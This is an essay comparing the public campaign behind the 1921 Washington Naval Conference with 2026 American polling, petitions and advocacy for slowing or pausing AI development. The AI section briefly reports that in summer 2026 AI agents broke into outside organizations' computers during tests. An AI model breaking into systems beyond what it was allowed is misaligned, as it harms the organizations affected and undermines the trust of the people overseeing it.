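On 23 June 1921 Harding told a committee of clergy that he could not move quickly on disarmament. Fifteen days later Charles Evans Hughes asked four governments whether they would come to Washington to discuss it. In an editorial on 13 July, the New Zealand *Daily News* pointed out that Harding had said only weeks earlier that he would take no steps toward a conference (Papers Past).

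Historians disagree about what changed Harding's mind. Some credit Congress and the public with forcing a reluctant president to act. Others argue that Harding and Hughes wanted a conference on their own terms and used the public mood to get one. Still others point to the cost of battleships, the expiring Anglo-Japanese alliance and British diplomacy, which might have produced talks even without Borah's campaign.

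### April to July 1921

The table lists events in Washington alongside those abroad. The July telegrams are in the State Department's published list, and most of the British dates come from Hall's *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930* (1990), a doctoral thesis that uses the records of both governments.

| Date | Washington | London and Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Harding tells Congress that the country will work with others toward disarmament but will not disarm alone | – |
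| 4 May | The Senate's naval committee rejects Borah's proposal, following Harding's wishes | – |
| 25 May | The Senate adopts the proposal | – |
| 28 June | – | Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, sounds out the American ambassador about talks on the Pacific and navies |
| 29 or 30 June | The House adopts the proposal after Harding drops his opposition | – |
| 2 July | Harding signs the resolution ending the war with Germany | The prime ministers of the British Empire agree to seek a conference on the Pacific |
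| 6 July | Hughes discusses the alliance and navies with the British ambassador | – |
| 7 July | – | The Tokyo press expects naval talks among the three powers |
| 8 July | Hughes sends his inquiry about armaments | The American ambassador cables the British proposal for a Pacific conference |
| 10 July | Harding's announcement goes to the press | The British government approves its wording |
| 12 July | Harding signs the naval act containing Borah's request | – |

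Hughes sent the inquiry before the naval act became law, so he was not following a legal instruction. He may have hurried to make the conference look like the president's idea before Harding had to sign the act containing Borah's proposal.

The American delegation's official report, which the U.S. Senate printed in 1922, gives a simpler account. It opens with the inquiry of 8 July, sent "by direction of the President", and says that this inquiry already linked armaments to the Far East. In fact, the first telegram concerned armaments alone, and Hughes proposed adding the Pacific only after the British cable. He had linked the two subjects in conversation on 6 July, so the delegates' account is not entirely false. But they were reporting to Harding, and their opening leaves out both Borah and the British.

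### The case that Congress forced Harding

Harding's behavior before July is the best evidence for this view. His allies fought Borah's amendment for a month. That spring Sir Auckland Geddes, the British ambassador, reported that the administration thought a disarmament conference would attract publicity, breed suspicion and achieve little. At the start of the year he had sent home a newspaper article that the British suspected of reflecting Harding's views. The article proposed waiting three years, until the American navy had passed Britain's, before negotiating. Erik Goldstein describes both reports in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). If Harding did want to build first and negotiate later, something made him give up that plan within months of taking office.

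C. Leonard Hoag studied public opinion in *Preface to Preparedness* (1941), while John Chalmers Vinson, writing in 1955, concentrated on the Senate. In Hall's summary, Vinson saw the conference as a sign that Congress had recovered a role in foreign affairs, and thought the Senate's insistence on peace and independence had pushed the administration toward treaties that gave some security without membership in an international organization. This is a claim about senators, who had their own reasons to assert themselves after their long fight with Wilson, even without public pressure. Neil Earle's 1998 study of church activists deals more directly with the petitioners, but mainly examines their tactics.

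Harding may have opposed the amendment because he resented Congress telling him what to do. Hall reports that Harding, guided by Hughes, considered it an unwarranted intrusion on the president's control of foreign policy. He could have objected to the instruction and still intended to hold a conference. Harding and Hughes both claimed afterwards that the administration had been working toward one throughout May and June.

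The records give them little support. The State Department's published papers on arranging the conference begin on 8 July 1921. Officials may have made some earlier preparations in private conversation, but a government that had spent two months planning a meeting of five powers would normally have asked its ambassadors what the other four would accept. George Harvey, the ambassador in London, had received no instructions even about the Anglo-Japanese alliance by 6 July. Edwin Denby, the secretary of the navy, had received an unofficial message that Britain would accept a fleet no larger than the American one. This would have been very valuable to American negotiators, but Denby did not answer the message and did not tell the State Department about it until much later.

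Harding was probably not against a conference in principle. His April message had left open the possibility of one, and Hall thinks that Harding could not risk seeming opposed to a popular peace movement, whatever his own views on naval disarmament. But the documents show no plan to hold a conference in 1921 until after the Senate had voted.

### The case that Harding and Hughes used the public

Thomas Buckley's 1970 history of American policy at the conference gives the leading part to Hughes. As Hall describes the argument, Hughes saw that Congress would not go on paying for a great navy and decided to stop the race on the best terms he could get. Buckley develops this in his own chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's volume, where he sets out five courses open to the administration in 1921. It could:

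- finish the ships of the 1916 program, fortify the Pacific islands and match any further building abroad;
- finish the ships but add no bases or supporting vessels;
- abandon the ships without asking for anything in return;
- join Britain and Japan in their alliance and divide Asia into spheres of influence;
- trade the unfinished ships for cuts abroad and an end to the alliance.

Buckley thinks Congress and the public would have supported only the last of these. He estimates that if all three powers had completed their programs, their capital ships in 1928 would have stood at about 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan. The treaty set the ratio at 5:5:3, so the United States held Japan to 60 percent of its own strength, instead of about 90, by giving up ships it might never have finished.

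Harding had other reasons to want the meeting in Washington. Raza, relying on Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) and a study by Lawrence Lenz, lists several. A host could influence the terms and spy on the visiting delegations. Harding also wanted to stabilize the Far East, succeed where Wilson had failed, and outflank Borah within the Republican Party. That last motive supports both sides of the dispute, because Harding would not have needed to outflank Borah if Borah's cause had been unpopular.

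Once the inquiry had gone out, Hughes almost immediately used publicity to press Japan. On 13 July, when Japan welcomed talks on armaments but hesitated over talks on the Far East, Hughes pointed out in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)* that the press already knew the other powers had accepted. If Japan held back, he wrote, opinion would almost surely turn against it. Harding's public language also changed. In the August announcement of the invitations, the White House (1921) declared that productive labor was "staggering under an economic burden" and that rivalry in armaments caused most of it, as Borah and Harriet Connor Brown had been saying since January. At the opening session, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Harding told the delegates that Americans wanted "less of armament and none of war" while William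 Jennings Bryan led the cheering from the gallery.

Buckley's argument explains the terms of the American offer better than it explains the administration's conduct that spring. If Harding and Hughes had understood by May that the unfinished fleet was worth more as a bargaining chip than as a navy, Borah's amendment would have suited them, and they could have accepted it then. Congress had also not yet refused to fund the fleet. In February the House had kept the money for the 1916 ships, and in May the Senate had voted for a big navy. The administration's doubts must have been about whether Congress would find the money in later years to finish the ships, and then to crew and repair them.

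The public also matters in this account because voters wanted lower taxes, which made Congress likely to stop paying for new warships. That gave Hughes a reason to bargain, even if those voters didn't belong to a peace society, attend a mass meeting or have any opinion about Japan. The organized campaigns gave him an audience once he had begun.

Other historians have emphasized domestic politics without deciding between these two kinds of pressure. In his foreword to the same volume, Ernest May writes that Buckley and Roger Dingman (*Power in the Pacific*, 1976) both stressed how much domestic politics had shaped governments' policies. Domestic politics here includes budgets and party rivals as well as petitions. Harold and Margaret Sprout's 1940 book, which May calls the first serious history of the conference, is best known for judging that the results left too much to hope, though it praised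 the willingness to take risks for peace. This emphasis on risk-taking places the Sprouts closer to the historians who stress Hughes's choices, since the campaigners risked very little.

### The case that talks would have come anyway

In *Peace and Disarmament*, Fanning (1994) considers a shared desire to save money a principal reason for the conference. He argues that the United States could afford a naval race, but Japan could not and Britain probably could not. British officials had worried about this for some time. At the end of 1919 the Admiralty counted 42 British battleships and battlecruisers against 16 American ones, but it expected the figures to be 43 and 35 by 1923, with the American ships newer and more heavily armed. Geddes warned Lloyd George, the prime minister, of a "most ruinous competition".

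In December 1920, the month of Borah's first resolution, Lloyd George told the government's defense committee that Britain had to reach a naval agreement with the United States. The committee told Geddes to make discreet inquiries in Washington and then come home for consultations without revealing why. In February Lloyd George put Lord Lee, who had an American wife and many Republican friends, in charge of the Admiralty. Hall reconstructs these steps from the British files. American church services and women's meetings did not prompt them.

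The British faced a deadline because their alliance with Japan was due for renewal in the summer of 1921. The prime ministers of the Empire were meeting in London to decide what to do about it. Canada strongly opposed renewal because it feared American retaliation if Britain stayed neutral in a war between the United States and Japan. Australia and New Zealand wanted to keep Japan friendly. A wider agreement including the Americans would let the British drop the alliance without insulting Japan. The prime ministers extended the alliance for a year from 13 July and had Curzon approach the other governments. He told Harvey that they hoped the United States would summon the conference. On 7 July, the day before Hughes sent his inquiry, the *Nichi Nichi Shimbun* was already telling Tokyo readers to expect a naval arrangement and an end to the alliance, according to Papers Past's *To Ensure Pease*.

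This strong case probably shows that some kind of conference on the Pacific was coming, but it is weaker evidence for a naval conference. Money had been just as short in November 1919, when Lord Grey, the ambassador in Washington, advised Lloyd George that even asking the Americans about their plans would cause friction. In March 1921 Parliament voted money for four new capital ships, and in April the cabinet did not take up Lee's offer to go to Washington. The British had wanted an agreement for more than eighteen months but had been afraid to propose one.

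They were also responding to Congress. Goldstein reports that William Hughes, the Australian prime minister, urged the meeting in London to follow up the Senate's vote on Borah's amendment, and that Curzon agreed. The vote had given them evidence that the Americans might be open to negotiation, whatever Harding's officials were telling Geddes. So we can't assume that British diplomacy would have been the same without Borah. When Harding's announcement reached London, a cable in the Dominion's *Conference at Washington* (1921) reported "Mr. Hughes", apparently the Australian, as saying that they had got all they set out to get.

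The British government then found it hard to decide how much credit to claim. On 9 July it denied in an official newspaper statement that it had started the proposed conference. On 11 July Lloyd George told the House of Commons that Curzon had spoken to the American and Japanese ambassadors and the Chinese minister the week before, hoping for an exchange of views that might lead to a conference (Papers Past reproduces the statement). Both statements were roughly true. The denial was probably tactful, since many Americans suspected that Britain got the better of every negotiation, and Harding would have had more trouble defending a conference that looked British.

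### Timing, agenda and ratification

The campaigns are more likely to have affected the conference's date than anything else about it. High costs, British anxiety and Hughes's dislike of the Anglo-Japanese alliance had all been present in the spring, when Harding was still resisting, so they do not explain why he acted in early July. Three things had changed by then: both chambers of Congress had voted for a conference, the United States was legally at peace with Germany, and Curzon had approached Harvey.

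The end of the war with Germany removed the reason Harding had given women's deputations for waiting, and Curzon's approach explains why the Pacific came up that week. Neither gave the United States a reason to discuss battleships before it had finished building its own. Buckley observes that the Americans might have had a stronger bargaining position if the conference had been held after the ships were complete, in about 1926, although he thinks few people would have supported building an expensive fleet in order to scrap it. Without the votes in Congress, Harding could have answered Curzon with talks about Asia and postponed the naval question. The votes made that politically awkward, which is the strongest evidence that pressure caused the naval conference, though it falls short of proof.

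The public campaigns had much less influence on the agenda. Borah had asked for three powers to meet about ships, whereas Hughes's telegram of 13 July listed equal commercial opportunity, the integrity of China and Russia, the former German islands, cable and radio communication, and the narcotics trade. Church leaders had wanted the powers to discuss Asian disputes, but according to the records, those topics were added because of London and Hughes's own interests. Hughes also ruled out immigration as a purely domestic matter, although the treatment of Japanese people in the United States was one of Sidney Gulick's main concerns.

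Public feeling mattered more when the treaties reached the Senate. The naval treaty was so popular that, as Buckley recounts, neither the Senate's foreign relations committee nor the House's naval committee held hearings on it, so naval officers who disliked it never got to testify. The foreign relations committee approved it unanimously after a few hours' discussion. The committee's chairman, Henry Cabot Lodge, scheduled the vote on the unpopular Four-Power Treaty first and said that the Senate had to approve it before the naval treaty. A senator who wanted to defeat it therefore had to risk the naval treaty as well. The Four-Power Treaty passed with four votes to spare, and the wish to save the naval treaty could easily account for that many.

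Harding had also prepared for the vote by including senators in his delegation, which Wilson had not done in Paris. Lodge and Oscar Underwood, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, had both helped negotiate the treaties they were now defending. The Republicans did not have enough senators to pass a treaty alone, so Underwood's support may have mattered as much as Lodge's scheduling.

### Opinion in Britain and Japan

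The British public was tired of paying for war, but Fanning thinks the cost of armaments aroused far less hostility in Britain than in the United States. Members of Parliament did raise the subject. On 27 June 1921, the day before Curzon first sounded out Harvey, A. T. Davies asked the government whether it had told its ambassador to open negotiations for a conference on armaments. Austen Chamberlain replied only that he did not want to make a further statement and that the imperial prime ministers were considering the question (Hansard 1921).

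Historians disagree about Lloyd George. Fanning says he had little interest in disarmament until the alliance forced him to consider it, and that a majority of the cabinet overrode him. Hall says he insisted on an agreement with the Americans as early as December 1920. Both accounts can be right, because Lloyd George dreaded a naval race but also thought the United States was an unreliable partner and was reluctant to give up the alliance with Japan for it. Neither historian suggests that British campaigners changed his mind.

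British ministers and officials seem to have thought of public opinion mainly as a source of blame. The naval staff advised leaving the initiative to the Americans so that the world would not blame Britain if the conference failed. Curzon expected failure and suggested adding a member of the opposition to the delegation. Lloyd George predicted that the newspapers would be full of the conference for a week or so and then lose interest. The government sent Arthur Balfour to Washington without written instructions, and after he arrived he had to cable London to say what he thought his task was. A cabinet under heavy public pressure to succeed would probably have prepared better.

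The one famous leader of Japan's campaign for arms limitation was Ozaki Yukio, who had sat in the Diet, the national legislature, since it first met in 1890. In February 1921 he proposed a resolution in favor of limiting naval armaments, which the lower house rejected by 285 votes to 38, according to the usual account. He then went on a speaking tour and gave his audiences postcards to record their views. By his own count, more than nine in ten of those who replied agreed with him. His audiences were hardly representative of Japan, but he did count individual answers, which the American Advisory Committee did not separate out in its total of 12 million.

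Fanning credits Ozaki's campaign in the press and the Diet with persuading more politicians to call for talks with Washington. But Ozaki could not threaten politicians as American campaigners threatened Congress, because only about three million people, all of them men, could vote in Japan. The army and navy ministers also did not depend on the Diet for their positions. The prime minister, Hara Takashi (Fanning calls him Hara Kei), had just taken a large naval building program through the Diet when it voted down Ozaki's proposal.

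Hara had his own reasons for changing course. The navy took the largest share of the national budget, and he had found that diplomacy alone could not calm American fears about the new ships. He did not want the British and Americans to reach an agreement without Japan, especially when the alliance was about to lapse. According to Fanning, he also hoped that working with the admirals on limitation would strengthen his cabinet against the army, which could take its case directly to the emperor. The admirals were divided, and in October the American ambassador reported that Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, was leading the argument for limitation. An assassin killed Hara on 4 November, eight days before the conference opened and after Kato had reached Washington.

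Japanese opinion was warier about the rest of the agenda. A statement that reached London in early August described some public suspicion of British and American intentions in the Pacific. In July, Curzon had feared that newspaper stories about an open-ended agenda would scare the Japanese off, according to the American ambassador (Harvey, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*). Hughes had expected publicity to have the opposite effect, and he turned out to be right. By 18 July the American chargé in Tokyo had an assurance that Japan would discuss both subjects. Japan accepted the formal invitation in late August, still hoping that the governments would draw up the agenda together before the conference met.

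By 1921 the British and Japanese governments already wanted relief from a naval race they could not afford, so no mass campaign had to persuade them. But neither could safely stop while the Americans kept building. Public pressure therefore mattered far more in Washington than it would have in London or Tokyo, because the American government had the largest unfinished program and the most to offer.

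Pressure on one government was not enough when the others wanted to build. In 1927 Calvin Coolidge, Harding's successor, called the same three powers to Geneva to extend the limits to smaller warships. American peace societies were thriving, and this time a president had taken the initiative without a fight in Congress. But the British wanted more cruisers than the Americans would accept, and the conference broke up without a treaty.

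## What the public says about slowing or limiting AI

Pollsters can now measure the public opinion that the Advisory Committee of 1921 had to guess from its mail. Since 2023 they have repeatedly asked samples of one or two thousand Americans about artificial intelligence. The answers leave little doubt about which side most people take on slowing or limiting AI, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people would press a government over it.

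Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are competing to build more capable AI systems. Restraining AI would mean deliberately slowing, pausing or capping that work. This differs from regulating how people use AI, though a poll question can easily mix the two. The issue became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside organizations' computers during tests. By October, even leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while President Donald Trump resisted one because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

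### Regulation, a slower pace and a halt

Regulation has the widest support. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 adults taken from 24 to 27 September 2026. In it, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Two thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22 percent said it was doing about the right amount, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a copy of the ABC report published by the radio station The Pulse of NH.

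Distrust of the companies probably explains part of this. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

People who want safety standards do not necessarily want restraint. A standard could delay a new system by a week or block it for years, depending on who wrote and enforced it. Quinnipiac's wording at least shows that most people would accept some delay for the sake of safety.

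The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 percent thought it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). But someone can think a technology is moving too fast without wanting anyone to slow it down.

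Quinnipiac asked what AI companies in the United States should do and offered four answers. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down, so 77 percent favored some form of restraint. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors tighter control of advanced AI, paid YouGov to survey 1,001 Americans. Seventy-two percent of voters already wanted to slow AI development, and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

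Support for a complete stop depends heavily on what else people can choose. Campaigning organizations paid for the first two polls in this table.

| Date and sample | What people could choose | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | For or against an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two thirds |
| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree that companies must prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it | 82 percent |
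| September 2026, 1,202 adults | One of four options, including slowing down | 30 percent |
| September 2026, 2,051 adults | Stopping AI completely, or milder courses | "Very few" |

The first poll is from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that also organized the two best-known petitions on the subject. The second is from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the third is from Quinnipiac, and the fourth is from CBS News/YouGov.

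The results differ partly because the pollsters asked about stopping different things. The AI Policy Institute asked only about superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, while CBS described an end to AI altogether. Question format also affects the results, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when the only alternative is to disagree, and few people want to say that a company should build something it cannot control. Quinnipiac let respondents choose a milder remedy, and more chose it than wanted to stop.

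A person who chose "slow down" in September might still accept a pause if the only alternative were to carry on as before. Together, the polls suggest that stopping is the first choice of a little under a third of Americans and that roughly another third would accept it, though combining them is risky because they were taken a year apart and worded differently.

In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked voters directly about superintelligence, and 63 percent said that regulation should aim to actively prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Most Americans had little reason to think about superintelligence at the time, so many respondents were probably reacting to the description in the question.

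Polls tell us least about public support for an international agreement, which was the one thing Borah's supporters all asked for. The closest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's question about who should determine how advanced AI develops. The top three answers were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. But someone who wants an international body of scientists to have a say might still oppose a treaty with China, and respondents did not have to weigh the inspections, concessions and risk of cheating that a treaty would involve.

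### Questions that mention China

Of the objections to slowing down, poll questions most often leave out Trump's. The 2025 Axios Harris poll, for example, did not mention a rival country. It found that 77 percent of people wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 percent preferred rapid progress despite mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

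From 12 to 15 December, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage potential risks to the United States, and developing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

Mentioning China seems to have barely changed the answers. But the two polls differed in other ways, and a proper test would give two versions of one question to random halves of the same sample. "Careful" is also an easy answer to choose, since a voter could want American companies to be careful and still expect them to stay ahead.

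CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a CBS News/YouGov survey, taken from 16 to 18 September 2026, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Many Americans therefore seem to want both, which is possible only if China slows down as well. People who hold both views ought logically to favor an agreement that binds the two countries, but this is an inference from their answers, not a view they stated.

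AP-NORC asked people to rate the government's priorities one at a time, so they never had to trade one off against another. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

The AI Policy Institute's September 2023 survey of 1,118 Americans included five different questions with the argument that "we" had better build superintelligence before China does. A majority rejected it each time, according to Vox. An organization that wants restraint commissioned those questions, but Fox, which has no such aim, got a similar result two years later. Most people still favor caution when they hear the argument about China, but it limits what they mean by caution, because the CBS respondents who would slow down do not seem willing to come second.

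### Party, age, sex and religion

Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast and want more regulation, but Democrats are more united. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In the ABC poll, 80 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of independents and 54 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

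The partisan gap almost disappears when pollsters ask about a principle. The AI Policy Institute found that 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The question of whether the government does enough is partly a question about Trump, whose own party is split over his record on AI. According to The Pulse of NH, 80 percent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. Many Republican voters would agree with a Republican officeholder who wanted restraint, but the officeholder would risk offending the president's most loyal supporters.

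Age differences are less consistent across polls. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, the oldest generation was the most cautious, with 91 percent of baby boomers preferring to get AI right rather than quickly, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z and 63 percent of millennials. Later polls found young adults at least as worried as older ones. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, 55 percent of those under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the first majority in that age group. Among all adults, the figure was 52 percent, up from 37 percent in 2021. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that young adults were also the most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for themselves.

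Young people's opinions may have shifted within a year. Pew's figures support this, because concern among people over 30 rose mainly before 2024 while concern among younger people kept rising. But the two polls measure different things, since Axios Harris asked how businesses should work and Pew asked how people felt.

In a December 2025 Fox poll, women were more likely than men to support a slower pace of AI development, and mothers were more likely than fathers, although majorities of every group wanted a careful approach.

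There is very little evidence on how opinion of AI varies by religion. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 voters in April 2026, 52 percent of Catholics had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 43 percent of all voters (*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Catholics are roughly a fifth of the electorate, so the figure probably rests on about 200 people and could be off by seven points either way. It also doesn't measure whether they want to restrain AI. Churches were among the best-organized supporters of naval limits in 1921, so a poll of Protestant or Catholic opinion on an AI pause would be useful.

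Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 percent across the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. The survey did not include China. Pew asked about mood, not policy, but an agreement to slow AI would need the consent of governments whose citizens may not feel much need for one.

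### Two petitions

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced a pause in response.

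The same organization published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people had signed it before the end of the year. The first signers included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

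The superintelligence statement asked for much more than the six-month pause, because its prohibition has no end date and leaves scientists and the public to decide when to lift it. But it covers a narrower range of systems. A company could keep improving its existing products and argue that none of them was superintelligence, and the statement does not define the point at which the company would have to stop. That vagueness helped get both Bannon and Rice to sign, much as church bodies in 1921 could agree on a "sweeping reduction" without mentioning tonnage.

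A signature shows that someone agreed with a text and was willing to be named in public. It is better evidence than some of the Advisory Committee's 12 million, because each signer at least acted individually. (Not every name is genuine. Early versions of the 2023 letter carried false signatures, including one for Xi Jinping, and the institute had to tighten its checks.)

Petition signatures do not show what share of the public agrees. People choose whether to sign, signers can live anywhere in the world, and people who disagree have no form to sign. Even 200,000 signatures, all from the United States, would represent fewer than one American adult in a thousand. A petition can be that small even when polls show large majorities, because most people who would say yes to a pollster never look for a petition.

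Signing a petition also doesn't show what a person would give up, since filling in a web form takes a minute. The employees of AI companies who signed their own letter in 2026 risked much more, because their managers could read the names. The most useful thing organizers get from a mass petition may be the contact details of people who might later call a legislator.

### How much weight voters give the issue

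Salience is the weight people give an issue when they vote, donate or contact officials. It can be low even when almost everyone agrees on the issue, and officials can then ignore the majority with little political risk.

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national vote after the summer's incidents. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

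Voters showed more concern about AI when pollsters asked about data centers. More than half told CBS News that AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important issue (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centers central to their campaigns. In the ABC poll in October, 72 percent opposed a new data center in their own community.

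People can oppose a data center for several reasons, and they don't always oppose more capable AI. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that when Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults in March, those who objected to a local data center mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise. A company could satisfy many of them by building in a desert and paying for its own power. But the two attitudes overlap, since voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed having a data center nearby. Restricting data centers would also limit the computing power available for training new systems, regardless of why people objected to them.

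There is also some evidence that voters were ready to reward restraint. Quinnipiac's poll of registered voters, published on 29 September, found that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026)). But this preference may matter only when voters find two candidates otherwise equally attractive. The same poll asked which party would do better on each of seven issues. On AI, 16 percent gave no opinion, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the other six, which suggests that a noticeable minority had not yet decided which party would handle AI better.

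The answer to that question also depends heavily on its form. Quinnipiac found the Democrats ahead on AI by 42 percent to 29. When AP-NORC offered "neither" as an answer, 39 percent chose it, and the Democrats' share fell to 23 percent against 21 for the Republicans. In the ABC poll, about half trusted neither party. Voters also disagree about which institution should act, whereas Borah's supporters had one request and one man to send it to. In December 2025, Fox found voters split among the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26) and Congress (24), with 11 percent choosing the president.

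None of these polls asked people to rank AI against other issues both before and after July, so it is hard to tell whether the summer's incidents raised the issue's salience. The polls do show that the incidents changed few minds about AI itself. In March, 55 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 percent did. The September poll also found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own, a surprisingly low share so soon after agents had done so.

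Fear of extinction is also less intense than the 73 percent suggests. When ABC asked whether the risk was high, a third said yes, compared with 73 percent for hacking and 65 percent for the loss of many jobs. People who mainly fear for jobs might prefer retraining or a tax to a limit on AI's capabilities.

Most people also do not yet feel that AI threatens them personally. In March, 70 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but 69 percent of employed respondents were not especially worried about their own, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. ABC found that 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, while 49 percent thought it was bad for them. People usually care more about an issue when they expect it to hurt them personally, and for now that applies more to electricity bills than to superintelligence.

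The public broadly agrees that AI companies should be subject to outside rules and should move more slowly. Polls by organizations with very different politics have found this since 2023, even when the questions mention China. Support for a halt is much weaker, and few people seem to have based their vote on any of these issues. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans did not want a new data center in their area, yet they voted mainly for the party whose president was promoting data centers.

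## Organized campaigns over AI restraint and the response of governments

The public mostly agrees with campaigners who want to slow AI. Other groups draw on the same public for support but want different things from AI companies, such as safer chatbots for children, protection for jobs, or no data center at the edge of town. Several of these groups met on 15 September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day event in Washington organized by the Future of Life Institute. According to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), the scheduled speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who sits with the Democrats; Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee; Steve Bannon; and the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the American Federation of Teachers. Sanders demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on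 superintelligence, but appearing on the same program did not commit the other speakers to either.

### Campaigns for a pause or a ban

The groups that work only on restraint are small. PauseAI, which the Dutch software developer Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to stop training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. It relies heavily on volunteers. Its protests up to 2025 typically drew dozens of people, but it did better with legislators. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing the AI laboratory Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises.

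ControlAI, a London organization, mainly lobbies legislators, one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of the British Parliament had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is an efficient way for a small staff to build support, but most leading AI companies are American, so a British law would have only limited power to restrain them.

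The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has published the most detailed proposal for a treaty. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until researchers learned to handle its dangers, which might take decades. Governments would limit the computing power anyone could use to train AI and, because they would not trust one another, would track the specialized chips that training requires. The institute's staff think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they also ask what governments should do if the chance were "only" 10 percent. They acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

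On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The small groups had been asking for something similar for three years, but the bill's timing probably owed more to the summer's security incidents and to what people inside the AI companies were saying.

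### Company insiders

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

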